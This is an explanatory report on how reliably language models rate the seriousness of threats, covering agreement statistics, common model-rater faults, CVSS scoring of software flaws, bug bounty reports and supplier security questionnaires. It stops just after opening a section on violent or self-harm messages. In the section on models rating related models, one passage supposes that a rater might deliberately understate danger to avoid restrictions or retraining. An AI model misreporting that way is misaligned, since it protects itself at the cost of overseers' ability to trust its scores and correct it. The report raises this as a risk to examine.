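# How well AI systems rate the seriousness of threats, including threats from AI itself

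## What a risk score is and how its reliability is measured

A risk score is a number or level that expresses how serious a threat is. Security teams score each new software flaw, threat assessors score threatening messages, and forecasters assign probabilities to possible disasters. Mainly because of the volume, much of this work now goes to language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer written prompts. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a public tracker of harm from AI that has language models rate incident reports, because human review becomes impractical as the number of reports grows. Whether anyone should act on a score depends on what it stands for and what it can be checked against.

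### From threat to number

Severity is how bad the harm is, or would be if it happened. Likelihood is how probable the harm is in a stated period and under stated conditions. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. Many scores in daily use leave one of them out. The best-known example is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard 0-to-10 rating for software flaws. The *CVSS v3.1 User Guide*, published by FIRST, which owns the system, has a section headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". Scores that include both can still blur them. If a company multiplies severity by likelihood, each rated from 1 to 5, a near-certain nuisance and a barely possible catastrophe both score 5.

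A language model returns text, so anyone who wants a rating from it has to ask for one as a writing task. The prompt contains the item to rate (such as a flaw, a message or an incident report), a scale (usually with a description of each level), and instructions on the form of the answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical prompt for a judge, which is a language model that scores its own or another model's output. The prompt contains a task description, the text to evaluate, sometimes a sample answer that deserves a 5, and a description of each score from 1 to 5. The judge must write feedback and then a single whole number, which a program extracts.

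The item being rated can also be an image. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, gave models pictures from the Clock Drawing Test, a bedside check for cognitive impairment in which a patient draws a clock face and a clinician scores it from 0 to 5. The models received the picture and the scoring rules and had to return the score in a fixed data format. The researchers forced any number outside the range back into it and set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero. Any of these choices can change the score. A risk score therefore depends on the prompt and settings as well as the model, and its reliability needs to be checked again when the prompt changes.

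### Reliability, validity and the missing right answer

Reliability is how consistently a threat gets the same score, either from the same rater on a second run or from different raters. It differs from validity, which is whether the score is correct. A model that returned 3 for every threat would be perfectly reliable on repeated runs, but its scores would be useless because they would not distinguish serious threats from minor ones.

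The easiest reliability test to run is self-consistency, which is how often a model gives the same rating when asked the same thing again. MIT measured it by running each model three times on each incident. A score that changes from run to run can hardly guide a decision, but high self-consistency proves little, because a model at temperature zero is designed to give nearly the same answer every time. Repeating a prompt also doesn't remove any error that the prompt itself introduces. Xu and colleagues averaged several readings of the same text to bring an AI judge's scores closer to those of human raters. Ten readings of an identical prompt gave only 8% of the improvement they got from ten readings with the scoring options in different orders.

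Validity is harder to test, because many threats have no right answer to compare a rating with. Some lie in the future, and some would happen at most once. If a threat rated 5 never happens, the rating may have been too high, luck may have prevented the harm, or someone may have read the rating and acted to prevent it. Severity also depends partly on values, so measurement alone can't determine, for example, how many leaked medical records are as bad as one broken leg.

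Researchers instead compare the model's ratings with reference ratings, usually from experts. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) compared models' labels with experts' labels for messages that might signal a mental health crisis. It does not claim that its categories predict what the sender will do. This limit applies widely, because agreement with experts shows only that a model can stand in for them, and the experts may be wrong.

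Human raters also disagree with each other. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and notes that most of them treat human ratings as the benchmark despite this variation. A model's agreement figure therefore means little without a human baseline, which is how well two human experts agree on the same items. This baseline can be low. When MIT's two reviewers rated the severity of AI incidents, their weighted kappa was only 0.31.

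### Six threats, rated twice

Suppose an expert and a model each rate six threats from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Threat | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Model minus expert | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Is this a good rater? The answer depends on the measure, and published studies differ in which one they report.

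Correlation (here Pearson's) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together along a straight line. For the six threats it is 0.97, which looks close to perfect. It would still be 0.97 if the model had added ten points to every rating, because correlation ignores any constant shift. Li and colleagues note that, in general, correlation measures association and can be high where agreement is low. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know which threat to look at first. Even for that purpose, the 0.97 doesn't show that the model gives both D and E a 5 at the top of the scale, where the expert rates them differently.

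Exact agreement is the share of items on which both raters give the same level. Here it is 1 in 6, which looks very poor. It doesn't reflect the size of a miss, so if the model had rated threat A a 5 instead of a 2, exact agreement would still be 1 in 6. It also doesn't correct for chance, and two raters who both give most items the same level will often match even without looking at the items. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the best models matched human ratings 79% of the time, but chance-corrected agreement between humans and models was between 0.34 and 0.44. A looser measure counts ratings within one level of each other as agreement. By that measure, agreement in the table is 6 in 6, which seems too lenient.

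Signed error is the average of the model's rating minus the reference rating, which is +0.83 here. It is the only one of these measures that shows whether the model rates too high or too low, and this affects decisions. If a company investigates every threat rated 4 or higher, it will investigate two threats using the expert's ratings and four using the model's. However, errors in opposite directions cancel, so a rater three levels too high on half the threats and three levels too low on the other half has a signed error of zero. Careful studies therefore also report the mean absolute error, which ignores the signs before averaging.

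Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for luck and takes account of the size of each miss. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) gives the standard definition for a scale with ℓ levels:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(\ell-1)^2}$$

*O* is the observed share of items that the first rater put at level *i* and the second at level *j*. *E* is the share expected by chance. *TripleGrader* (2026) defines it as the share of items that the first rater put at *i* multiplied by the share that the second put at *j*. The weight *w* is zero when the raters agree. On a five-level scale, it is 1/16 when they differ by one level, 4/16 when they differ by two, and 1 when they differ by four. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

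For the six threats, the 16 cancels, so kappa depends only on the squared differences. Five misses of one level over six threats give a mean squared difference of 5/6, or about 0.83. This equals the signed error only because every miss is exactly one level upwards. The chance figure comes from pairing each expert rating with each model rating. The squared differences for these 36 pairs add up to 126, a mean of 3.5. Kappa is then 1 − 0.83/3.5, or 0.76.

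A kappa of 0.76 falls in the band that Landis and Koch labelled "substantial" in 1977. They offered no evidence for where they drew the lines, and the label seems odd for a model that matched the expert on only one of six threats. Kappa also doesn't show whether a model's ratings are too high or too low. A model that rated threat A correctly and the other five one level too low would also get exactly 0.76. Nor does kappa show whether the errors are consistent. This model's errors are consistent, because subtracting one point from every rating in its row would make it match the expert on five of the six threats, with a kappa of 0.94.

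Kappa also depends on the choice of weights. With linear weights, under which a miss of two levels counts twice as much as a miss of one, the same twelve ratings give a kappa of 0.44. With no weights, so that every miss counts the same, they give −0.03, slightly worse than chance. In a real example from *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven items on a four-point scale, agreed on five and differed by one point on two. Kappa was 0.74 with quadratic weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.53 with none. The raters had committed to quadratic weights before comparing their answers, as raters should. The paper prints the raw counts next to the kappa, and with only seven items the counts are probably more informative.

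Kappa also depends on how the scores are distributed. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) cautions that the correction for chance can make kappa misleadingly high or low when most scores fall in one part of the scale. Threat ratings often cluster this way because catastrophes are rare in most collections. Kappas from different collections are therefore a poor basis for ranking models.

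### Intraclass correlation and calibration

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is common in medicine and education. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) defines it as the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the items. The rest is disagreement and noise. The ICC has several versions, which can give very different values for the same ratings. The version for absolute agreement counts it as an error when one rater scores every item higher by the same amount, and it gives about 0.79 for the six threats. The version for consistency ignores that shift and gives about 0.95. If a study reports "the ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether its model rates everything too high.

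The same measure shows how much more reliable the reference rating becomes when it averages more experts. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays. For the organisation of the essay, the absolute-agreement figure was .621 for a single reader and .831 for the mean of all three. The standard formula for averaging *k* raters who each have reliability ρ, *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), gives the same .831. The same model will therefore tend to look better against an average of experts than against one expert. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* instead compares the model with each of two human raters separately and then averages the two results. Either method is acceptable, but readers need to know which one was used to interpret a figure.

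When a rater states probabilities, calibration is how closely they match how often the events happen. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the threats it gives a 10% chance should occur. Calibration is measured against events rather than opinions, but this requires many events with known outcomes, and no such record exists for a catastrophe that can happen at most once. A model can also be well calibrated without being able to tell one threat from another, as when 10% of threats come true and it answers "10%" every time. Zhang and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the fit between a rater's average score and the true score at each level of a scale.

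All of these figures need enough items, and expert ratings cost money. In *Beyond Training*, one changed rating out of seven would have moved the weighted kappa by about 0.13. With the six threats, changing the model's rating of threat A from 2 to 5 lowers kappa from 0.76 to 0.17. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which items people should rate when the budget is small. Several models first score every item. The method then draws random subsets and keeps the one in which the judge agrees with the other models about as much as it does over the whole collection. Human raters score only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this cut the error in the estimated reliability by an average of 18.7% compared with choosing items at random. The method assumes that a subset typical of agreement between models is also typical of agreement between models and people,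 which could fail where all the models make the same mistake.

### Common faults of model raters

Li and colleagues found weighted kappas from 0.00 to 0.97 in the essay-scoring literature, so no single figure can describe how reliable language models are as raters in general. Certain faults do recur, and most of the careful evidence on them comes from studies of essays, summaries and medical drawings. Applying this evidence to threats is an inference, but a fairly safe one because the prompts have the same form.

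One of these faults is bunching, in which the scores gather in a narrow band and leave the ends of the scale almost empty. MIT lists it among the known hazards of rating AI incidents with language models. Zhang and colleagues measured it on 597 clock drawings, about 100 for each level from 0 to 5. GPT-5 came within one level of the human score on 92% of them, about as often as the best system the researchers had trained for the task. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 5 to only 22 of the 100 that deserved a 5. It also gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, so it was able to use the top score. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly. Adding thirty scored examples to GPT-5's prompt raised its accuracy on the true fives from 22% to 52%, but on the true zeros only from 35% to 41%. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that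 training on human preferences passes on a human reluctance to give extreme scores.

Bunching is a problem for threat ratings because the emergencies are at the top of the scale. Common measures can miss it completely. A rater that answered 3 to all six threats in the table would have a signed error of zero and would match the expert twice, better than the model on both measures, but its kappa would be zero. A simple way to detect bunching is to compare the ratings level by level, which shows how the rater scored threats whose true rating is 1 or 5.

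Slightly rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also substantially alter a judge's verdict, according to earlier experiments summarised in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025).

Zhang and colleagues saw the effect on a 0-to-5 severity scale when they kept the scale but removed the medical vocabulary from GPT-5's prompt and presented the task as a judgement of image quality. The mean absolute error rose from 0.67 to 0.82, and accuracy on cases with a true score of 5 fell from 22% to 5%. They had thought the medical words might be making the model overcautious, but the words were improving its ratings.

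The order in which a prompt lists things can also change a rating, even when the threat is the same. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* cites work in which reordering the candidate answers flipped a judge's preference. Xu and colleagues tested the order of the scoring options with six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They rotated the descriptions of the five scores so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias and GPT-OSS-120B had almost none. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest on scales with three or five levels and stronger on scales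 with two or nine.

When a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, changing the order of the criteria shifted the average score on a criterion by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale, nearly the full gap between neighbouring levels. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the labels used for the scores and the score attached to a sample answer can also change the result, though neither should matter.

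### When the threat is a model like the rater

Four further problems can arise when a language model rates itself or a closely related model. First, models that learned from similar data by similar methods tend to miss the same things, so the rater can overlook the very flaw that makes the rated model dangerous, even without favouritism. Second, judges can score their own output higher than its quality warrants, an effect that researchers have measured. One explanation that Xu and colleagues cite is that models favour familiar text, meaning text whose next word they can easily predict, and their own text and that of related models tends to fit this description. Third, a developer's training shapes how its model talks about AI risk, the company and itself, so a calm or alarmed score may reflect that training instead of the evidence in the prompt. Fourth, a model might deliberately misreport,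 for example by understating a danger because an honest score could lead to restrictions or retraining. Using a rater from another developer is a sensible check on the preference for familiar text, but it does little to catch flaws that models across the industry miss. Deliberate misreporting is the hardest of the four problems to rule out, because a model that did it well would return steady, plausible scores close to what the experts expected.

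## Software flaws and gaps in company security

Software flaws are a good test of how well models rate severity, because analysts have already publicly scored tens of thousands of them. Each disclosed flaw gets a numbered entry and a short description in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then add a severity score in the National Vulnerability Database, but they have fallen behind. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports 40,009 new entries in 2024, over 38% more than the year before, for a team of 21 people. Since April 2026, NIST has scored only the flaws it considers high priority, according to *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026). Companies must get scores for the rest elsewhere,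 and a language model can provide them cheaply.

### How a flaw gets its score

CVSS rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the rater answers eight narrower questions, called base metrics, instead of judging severity directly. Each answer has a fixed weight.

| Metric | What it records | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
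| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone else must act, for example by opening a file | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the attack reaches beyond the security authority of the flawed component | Unchanged, changed |
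| Confidentiality (C) | Loss of secrecy | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity (I) | Unauthorised changes to data | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability (A) | Loss of service | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The eight answers together form the vector, which analysts write as a string such as AV:N/AC:L/PR:H/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H. A formula turns it into a number. If scope is unchanged, the two parts of the formula are:

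$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \big(1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big)$$

The score is their sum, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10, except that a flaw with no impact scores 0. A changed scope means a steeper impact formula, higher weights for low and high privileges, and a total multiplied by 1.08. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10 Critical. Raters use judgement only in choosing the vector, so two raters who agree on it must get the same score unless one of them makes an arithmetic mistake.

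One misread metric can still change the score a great deal. CVE-2024-0003 is a flaw in a data storage system's software. According to its description, a "malicious user" could use a "remote administrative service" to create an account with privileged access. In NIST's vector, printed above, the attacker needs high privileges. Impact is 5.87 and exploitability is 1.23, and their sum of about 7.11 rounds up to 7.2, or High. A model that Dixit and colleagues trained for the task got the other seven metrics right but chose "none" for privileges. That raises the privileges weight from 0.27 to 0.85 and exploitability to 3.89, so the score becomes 9.8, or Critical.

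Dixit and colleagues suspect that NIST inferred from "administrative" that the attacker must already be an administrator, and that the phrase "malicious user" led the model to rate the flaw as one anyone could exploit. They consider the model's rating defensible because the description is ambiguous. Even so, a company that patches Critical flaws first would prioritize this one because of a single metric. A rater can get seven of eight metrics right and still get the level wrong, so the share of correct metrics and the share of correct levels need to be treated separately.

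### Six general models on public entries

Jafarikhah and colleagues gave six general-purpose models the descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws published since 2019. They included two scored examples in the prompt and asked for the eight metrics but not a final score. They then compared the answers with the metrics published with each entry. They withheld the CVE numbers because including them in a trial on 1,000 entries had sharply raised accuracy, apparently because the models used them to recall the published metrics instead of working them out. Removing the numbers doesn't fully solve this problem, since a model may also remember the description.

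The table shows the share of entries for which GPT-5, the best of the six overall, chose the published value. The last column shows the share a rater would match by always choosing the most common value.

| Metric | GPT-5 (%) | Other five models (%) | Always the commonest value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 88.0 | 79.0 to 89.4 | 72.7 |
| Attack complexity | 84.7 | 77.7 to 81.9 | 83.9 |
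| Privileges required | 71.6 | 58.5 to 69.7 | 49.5 |
| User interaction | 89.0 | 75.2 to 87.9 | 63.3 |
| Scope | 76.7 | 69.5 to 76.1 | 67.8 |
| Confidentiality | 76.1 | 56.5 to 74.0 | 45.4 |
| Integrity | 78.1 | 55.7 to 75.4 | 37.3 |
| Availability | 68.0 | 51.1 to 66.1 | 39.7 |

GPT-5 scored 84.7% on attack complexity and 78.1% on integrity, but its attack complexity score was less than a point above that of a rater that always answered "low". The other five models did worse than that rater. On integrity, GPT-5 beat a rater that always gave the same answer by about 41 points. Privileges, the metric that went wrong in the storage example, was GPT-5's second weakest, and the models often confused "low" with "none".

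GPT-5 averaged 79% accuracy across the eight metrics, but the score depends on all eight. If errors on different metrics were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight right for only about 15% of flaws. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster on the same difficult entries. The model that Dixit and colleagues trained averaged 88% per metric. It would get all eight right for about 36% of flaws if its errors were independent, but it did so for 49%.

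The models also often made errors on the same entries. All six gave the wrong availability value for 28.7% of flaws and the wrong attack complexity for 17.9%. A program trained to combine the six models' answers scored only about one point higher than GPT-5 alone. Jafarikhah and colleagues conclude that the descriptions leave out necessary facts. This is plausible, but shared errors could also come from similar training or from incorrect reference ratings. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite earlier research in which 68% of human participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same flaws again, so at least some of the disagreement must come from the human raters.

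The models gave no final scores, so these results don't show whether their scores would be too high or too low overall. This is a serious gap for a company with a patching queue, because consistently high scores would fill the top of the queue with minor flaws, while random errors would make it less efficient.

### Bug bounty reports

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its software. Their reports are much longer than CVE descriptions. They contain steps for reproducing the flaw, the reporter's account of the damage it could do, and often attack code that works. Rewards typically grow with severity, so the reporter has a reason to make the damage sound alarming.

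*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform. The reference rating for each report was the vector that the reporter and the software's vendor had agreed on. The models ranged from small ones that a company could run itself to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama 3.1. The study used four prompts: a bare request, one with reasoning steps, one with a scored example, and one with both. DeepSeek-R1 reasons anyway, so it was not given the prompts with reasoning steps, which left 30 combinations of model and prompt.

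The best combinations gave the correct level for 49.58% of reports. Answering "Medium" every time would have been correct for 39.17%, and a simple statistical method based on word counts reached 42.92%. With only 240 reports, a figure near 50% is uncertain by about six points either way, so the advantage over word counts is barely established. Even the most accurate combination missed the agreed score by 1.58 points on average. The choice of prompt made little difference for the larger models. The small models often failed to do the task. Given the bare request, Mistral-7B answered a different question for 116 of the 240 reports.

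The errors tended to be overestimates. Every combination overestimated the seriousness of at least 45.4% of the reports, and one overestimated 91.0%. Another combination's errors were close to balanced, since it underestimated 47.9% of the reports and overestimated at least 45.4%.

The models failed most clearly on the 25 Low reports. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of them. Seven of the eight models rated too many reports High. The number rated Critical varied more, from 2 to 46, compared with 43 in the reference ratings. Some models seem to have both overrated reports and bunched their scores away from the ends of the scale, as happened with the clock drawings. Feng and colleagues suggest that Low is so hard because it requires confidence that no plausible route to serious damage exists, which a report rarely establishes, while one such route is enough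 to support a high score.

Some mistakes were arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama both gave 9.8 for a vector that scores 10.0. Using a program to apply the formula removes this kind of error.

To find the source of the other errors, Feng and colleagues closely examined the models' reasoning on four reports. In one, an attacker could overwrite files, and the reporter added that this might allow further attacks. The agreed vector rated the confidentiality impact "none" because the flaw disclosed no data. Every model that returned a usable rating chose "high" because it treated the possible further attacks as though they had happened. The models also confused scope with the amount of damage. In an example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word compromises all the system files on a computer, but the scope is unchanged because Word and those files fall under the same authority.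 All eight models answered "changed". When a report omitted something, the models tended to assume the worst plausible case.

Feng and colleagues present this as a careful reading of a few cases, and they didn't count how often each mistake occurred across the 240 reports. They also acknowledge that stronger models existed when they wrote, so the accuracy figures may already be out of date. Their small trial with a newer model, described below, suggests that the arithmetic has improved but that models still extend attacks beyond the evidence.

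### Small models trained for the task

An undisclosed flaw is sensitive information, and many companies would prefer not to send it to an outside AI service, so small models that they can run themselves are attractive. Dixit and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on flaws from 2022 and 2023, then tested it on 36,325 flaws from 2024. Splitting the data by date matters because near-identical descriptions recur, and a random split could put almost the same text in both the training and test sets.

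The comparison method counts words and pairs of words in the description, gives more weight to rare ones, and fits a standard statistical classifier to the result, without understanding language in any ordinary sense.

| Measure on the 2024 flaws | Trained Phi-3.5-mini | Word counts with the CVSS formula |
|---|---|---|
| Correct severity level | 69.9% | 67.1% |
| All eight metrics correct | 48.8% | 44.1% |
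| Average miss in points | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| True Critical flaws found | 76.9% | 73.3% |
| True Low flaws found | 11.4% | 6.2% |

The language model did better on every line, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for its lead on the first three. But the lead is small, and the model took 2.5 hours to train, while the researchers fitted and tested all their word-count methods in nine minutes. Both systems seem to predict severity mostly from the association between certain words and certain scores. The trained model also shows the familiar weakness at the low end, missing the score by 2.9 points on average when true severity was Low. It rated 7,568 flaws Critical, compared with NIST's 4,800, and NIST agreed on fewer than half of those 7,568. Dixit and colleagues advise checking any predicted 9.8 before it changes a company's priorities.

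Without the training, the same model chose the right level for only 20.8% of a sample of 2,000 flaws. Its answers were also internally inconsistent. The prompt asked for the eight metrics, the score and the level, but the written score matched the score calculated from the model's own metrics in only 3.4% of cases. The level matched the written score in 37.0%. A company that used the written levels would see 62.4% of all flaws marked Critical, compared with 13.3% in NIST's ratings. If it calculated the levels from the metrics instead, it would see 3.4%.

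Whether the same answers were too high or too low therefore depended on how they were read. Using the vector raised level accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%, still below the 47.5% from answering "Medium" every time. But it also increased the average error in the scores from 1.58 to 2.08 points. Computing the score with the formula guarantees that it matches the vector, but doesn't correct errors in the vector. In the training examples, the eight metrics always came before the score, and after training the written score matched the vector in 99.8% of cases.

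Luxembourg's computer emergency centre already runs a trained model of this kind, VLAI, as part of a free public look-up service (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025). It chose the right level for 82.8% of test entries. Dixit and colleagues point out that VLAI's makers split the data at random and included flaws from 2024, so this result can't be compared with the 69.9% that Dixit's team reported. In a separate check on flaws that had no score yet, VLAI's level matched the later official one about 85% of the time, but Bonhomme and Dulaunoy don't say how many flaws they checked.

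Scoring a flaw from its code is harder than scoring it from a description. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, gave models short pieces of faulty C and C++ code. With three examples in the prompt, the small model they recommend for use on a company's own machines had a mean squared error of about 7. This means it typically missed by about 2.6 points, such as by scoring a 9.8 flaw as 7.2.

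### A supplier's security answers

Companies also need to judge the security of other organisations, and models have erred in the opposite direction on this task. Before giving a supplier access to its network, a company often sends it a security questionnaire. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) wrote 18 questions of this kind, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security practices from the Center for Internet Security. They answered the questions as one imaginary mid-sized technology company. As in real questionnaires, the answers were mostly favourable but mentioned some weaknesses. For instance, the company's inventory covers about 98% of its hardware but only about 85% of its software.

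Five models and 50 people rated the risk in each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). Each model rated every answer five times in separate conversations, and the researchers averaged the results. The people were volunteers recruited through social networks, universities and companies. Thirty-two held senior or expert positions, but only 21 worked in information security, and most of the others worked elsewhere in technology.

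The human participants' ratings averaged 3.60 and the models' averaged 1.94. Senior and expert staff averaged 3.87, which was 1.93 points above the models. Less senior participants averaged 3.12, which was 1.18 points above the models. The signed errors below use each group's average as the reference rating.

| Model | Average rating | Signed error against senior and expert staff | Signed error against less senior staff | Correlation with all 50 people |
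|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | −0.95 | −0.20 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | −2.00 | −1.25 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | −2.14 | −1.39 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | −2.18 | −1.43 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | −2.37 | −1.62 | 0.71 |

The correlation between the models' averages and the people's averages was 0.81, so the two groups ranked the answers similarly. Both rated the incomplete software inventory as the most worrying. But if the company followed up every answer rated 3 or higher, it would pursue 17 of the 18 answers using the people's averages and 3 using the models'.

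Pinto and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that the models consistently underestimate risk. The difference between ChatGPT 5's ratings and those of the less senior participants was small enough to be due to chance, and on three questions at least one model gave a higher rating than the people's average. More importantly, nobody knows the right ratings. The supplier is fictional, so there are no breach records to show whether 1.94 or 3.60 was closer to the true risk.

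The people's ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far individuals lie from the average) of 2.44 points. The models' average was about two-thirds of a standard deviation below the people's, so many individual participants probably gave ratings as low as the models did. The significance tests compare averages across the 18 questions. They show that the gap appears on most questions, but not that the models fall outside the normal range of human opinion. The correlation of 0.81 is with the average of 50 people, and would probably be lower with any one of them.

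### Why the errors point in opposite directions

The most appealing explanation is that models accept the claims in the text they rate. Bug hunters earn more for severe flaws, and suppliers want to look safe. A model that accepts both accounts would overrate the severity of flaws and underrate the risk from suppliers, which is the observed pattern.

Feng and colleagues had a model rewrite four bug reports in a fixed structure that separated the reporter's claims from the demonstrated effects and left out the attack code. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model than the eight in the main test, then scored both versions. The rewriting lowered its scores for three of the reports, from 9.1 to 7.5, from 9.8 to 7.8 and from 6.1 to 4.2. The last report concerned a website that let users change their account's e-mail address without a password. Claude inferred from the original report that an attacker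 could take over the account, though the reporter had never claimed this.

Presentation affected the score in a handful of cases. But the new structure changed several things at once, and in the second report the score fell because the new version stated who could reach the faulty code. In the e-mail case, an earlier rewrite that explicitly denied any claim of a takeover had scored 2.4, so the rewriter's wording mattered too. The idea is still conjecture for suppliers, because Pinto and colleagues didn't rewrite the answers in a neutral voice or have an imaginary auditor report the same facts. Persuasion also can't fully explain why flaws are overrated, because the model that Dixit and colleagues trained overrated them by 0.33 points on average from short public descriptions that contain little advocacy. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy warn that a vendor could lower a flaw's score by choosing vague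 words, but they did not test this.

Part of the difference may come from the reference ratings. Huntr and NIST's database had both rated the four reports that Feng and colleagues rewrote, and they disagreed on three. For the e-mail flaw, Huntr's agreed score was 8.1 and the database's was 3.5, so Claude's original rating of 6.1 was 2 points too low by one reference and 2.6 too high by the other. In the supplier study, using less senior staff's ratings as the reference instead of senior staff's cuts ChatGPT 5's error from 0.95 points to 0.20. These comparisons show that the choice of reference can change both the size and the direction of an error. They don't show that it explains the overall pattern, and four flaws are too few to settle that. Feng and colleagues note that no benchmark yet records how much independent experts differ on the same bug report, so there is also no human baseline.

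The scale affects ratings more than one might expect. In NIST's ratings for 2024, the most common values are network access, low complexity, no privileges, no user interaction, unchanged scope, and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Together, these eight values produce a score of 9.8, yet NIST gave that score to only 10.5% of flaws. A rater that assumes the most common value whenever the description omits a detail will therefore drift towards Critical, even without evidence that the flaw is that serious.

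This fits the results for the word-count methods. When Dixit and colleagues used word counts to predict the eight metrics and then applied the formula, the scores were 0.33 points too high on average, the same as for the trained language model. When they used word counts to predict the score directly, the error was only 0.08. Feng and colleagues considered the overrating specific to language models because their own word-count methods mostly answered "Medium", but those methods predicted the score or the level directly. Building a score from separate metrics therefore seems to cause some of the overrating in any kind of system. The link to descriptions that omit relevant details is inferred from these figures, and nobody has checked it flaw by flaw.

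The supplier study used a very different scale, from 0 to 10 with a description only at each end. Most of the answers were good, so sensible ratings would lie near the bottom, where someone who should choose 1 can err by only one point downwards but by up to nine upwards. The average of fifty people's scattered ratings could therefore be well above the average of five nearly identical model runs, even if the typical person agreed with the model. This is also conjecture, but comparing the median ratings, which a few high scores hardly affect, would be a quick way to check it.

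The effect of missing context has been tested more, with mixed results. Dixit and colleagues found that the trained model chose the right level for 61.7% of the flaws with the shortest descriptions and about 74% of those with longer ones. Jafarikhah and colleagues found no strong correlation between length and accuracy. Both findings can hold if extra words help only up to a point, as the levelling-off at about 74% suggests. Adding the product's name and the type of weakness in coded form did not help in their trial, probably because the description already contained both. These results don't show whether models rate flaws too high or too low when facts are missing. The evidence that they assume the worst comes from the four reports that Feng and colleagues read closely. The scoring rules are partly responsible, since the CVSS user guide tells assessors to assume a "reasonable worst case"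 for faulty library code, which many different programs may use.

With the supplier, the models evidently did not assume the worst. For the hardware inventory, which leaves about 2% of the equipment unaccounted for, the models' average rating was 1.2 and the people's was 3.7. The people may have based their ratings on the missing 2%, and the models on the other 98%. If so, a gap in the evidence can affect a model's rating differently depending largely on whether the surrounding text is alarming or reassuring, which is again a matter of persuasion.

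The studies also used different models on different material, so differences between the models could partly explain the change of direction. An experiment would separate several of these explanations if it had the same models rate the same facts about a supplier twice, once in the supplier's words and once in the words of an outsider paid for each weakness found.

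## Messages that suggest violence or self-harm

Misjudging a message can do more harm than overrating a software flaw, which costs a security team some working hours. If a chatbot company overrates a message, police may turn up at the home of someone who was only letting off steam, and if it underrates one, someone may die. Messages are also harder to judge than bug reports, because people joke, exaggerate and play down plans they have already made, and the rater usually has only their words.

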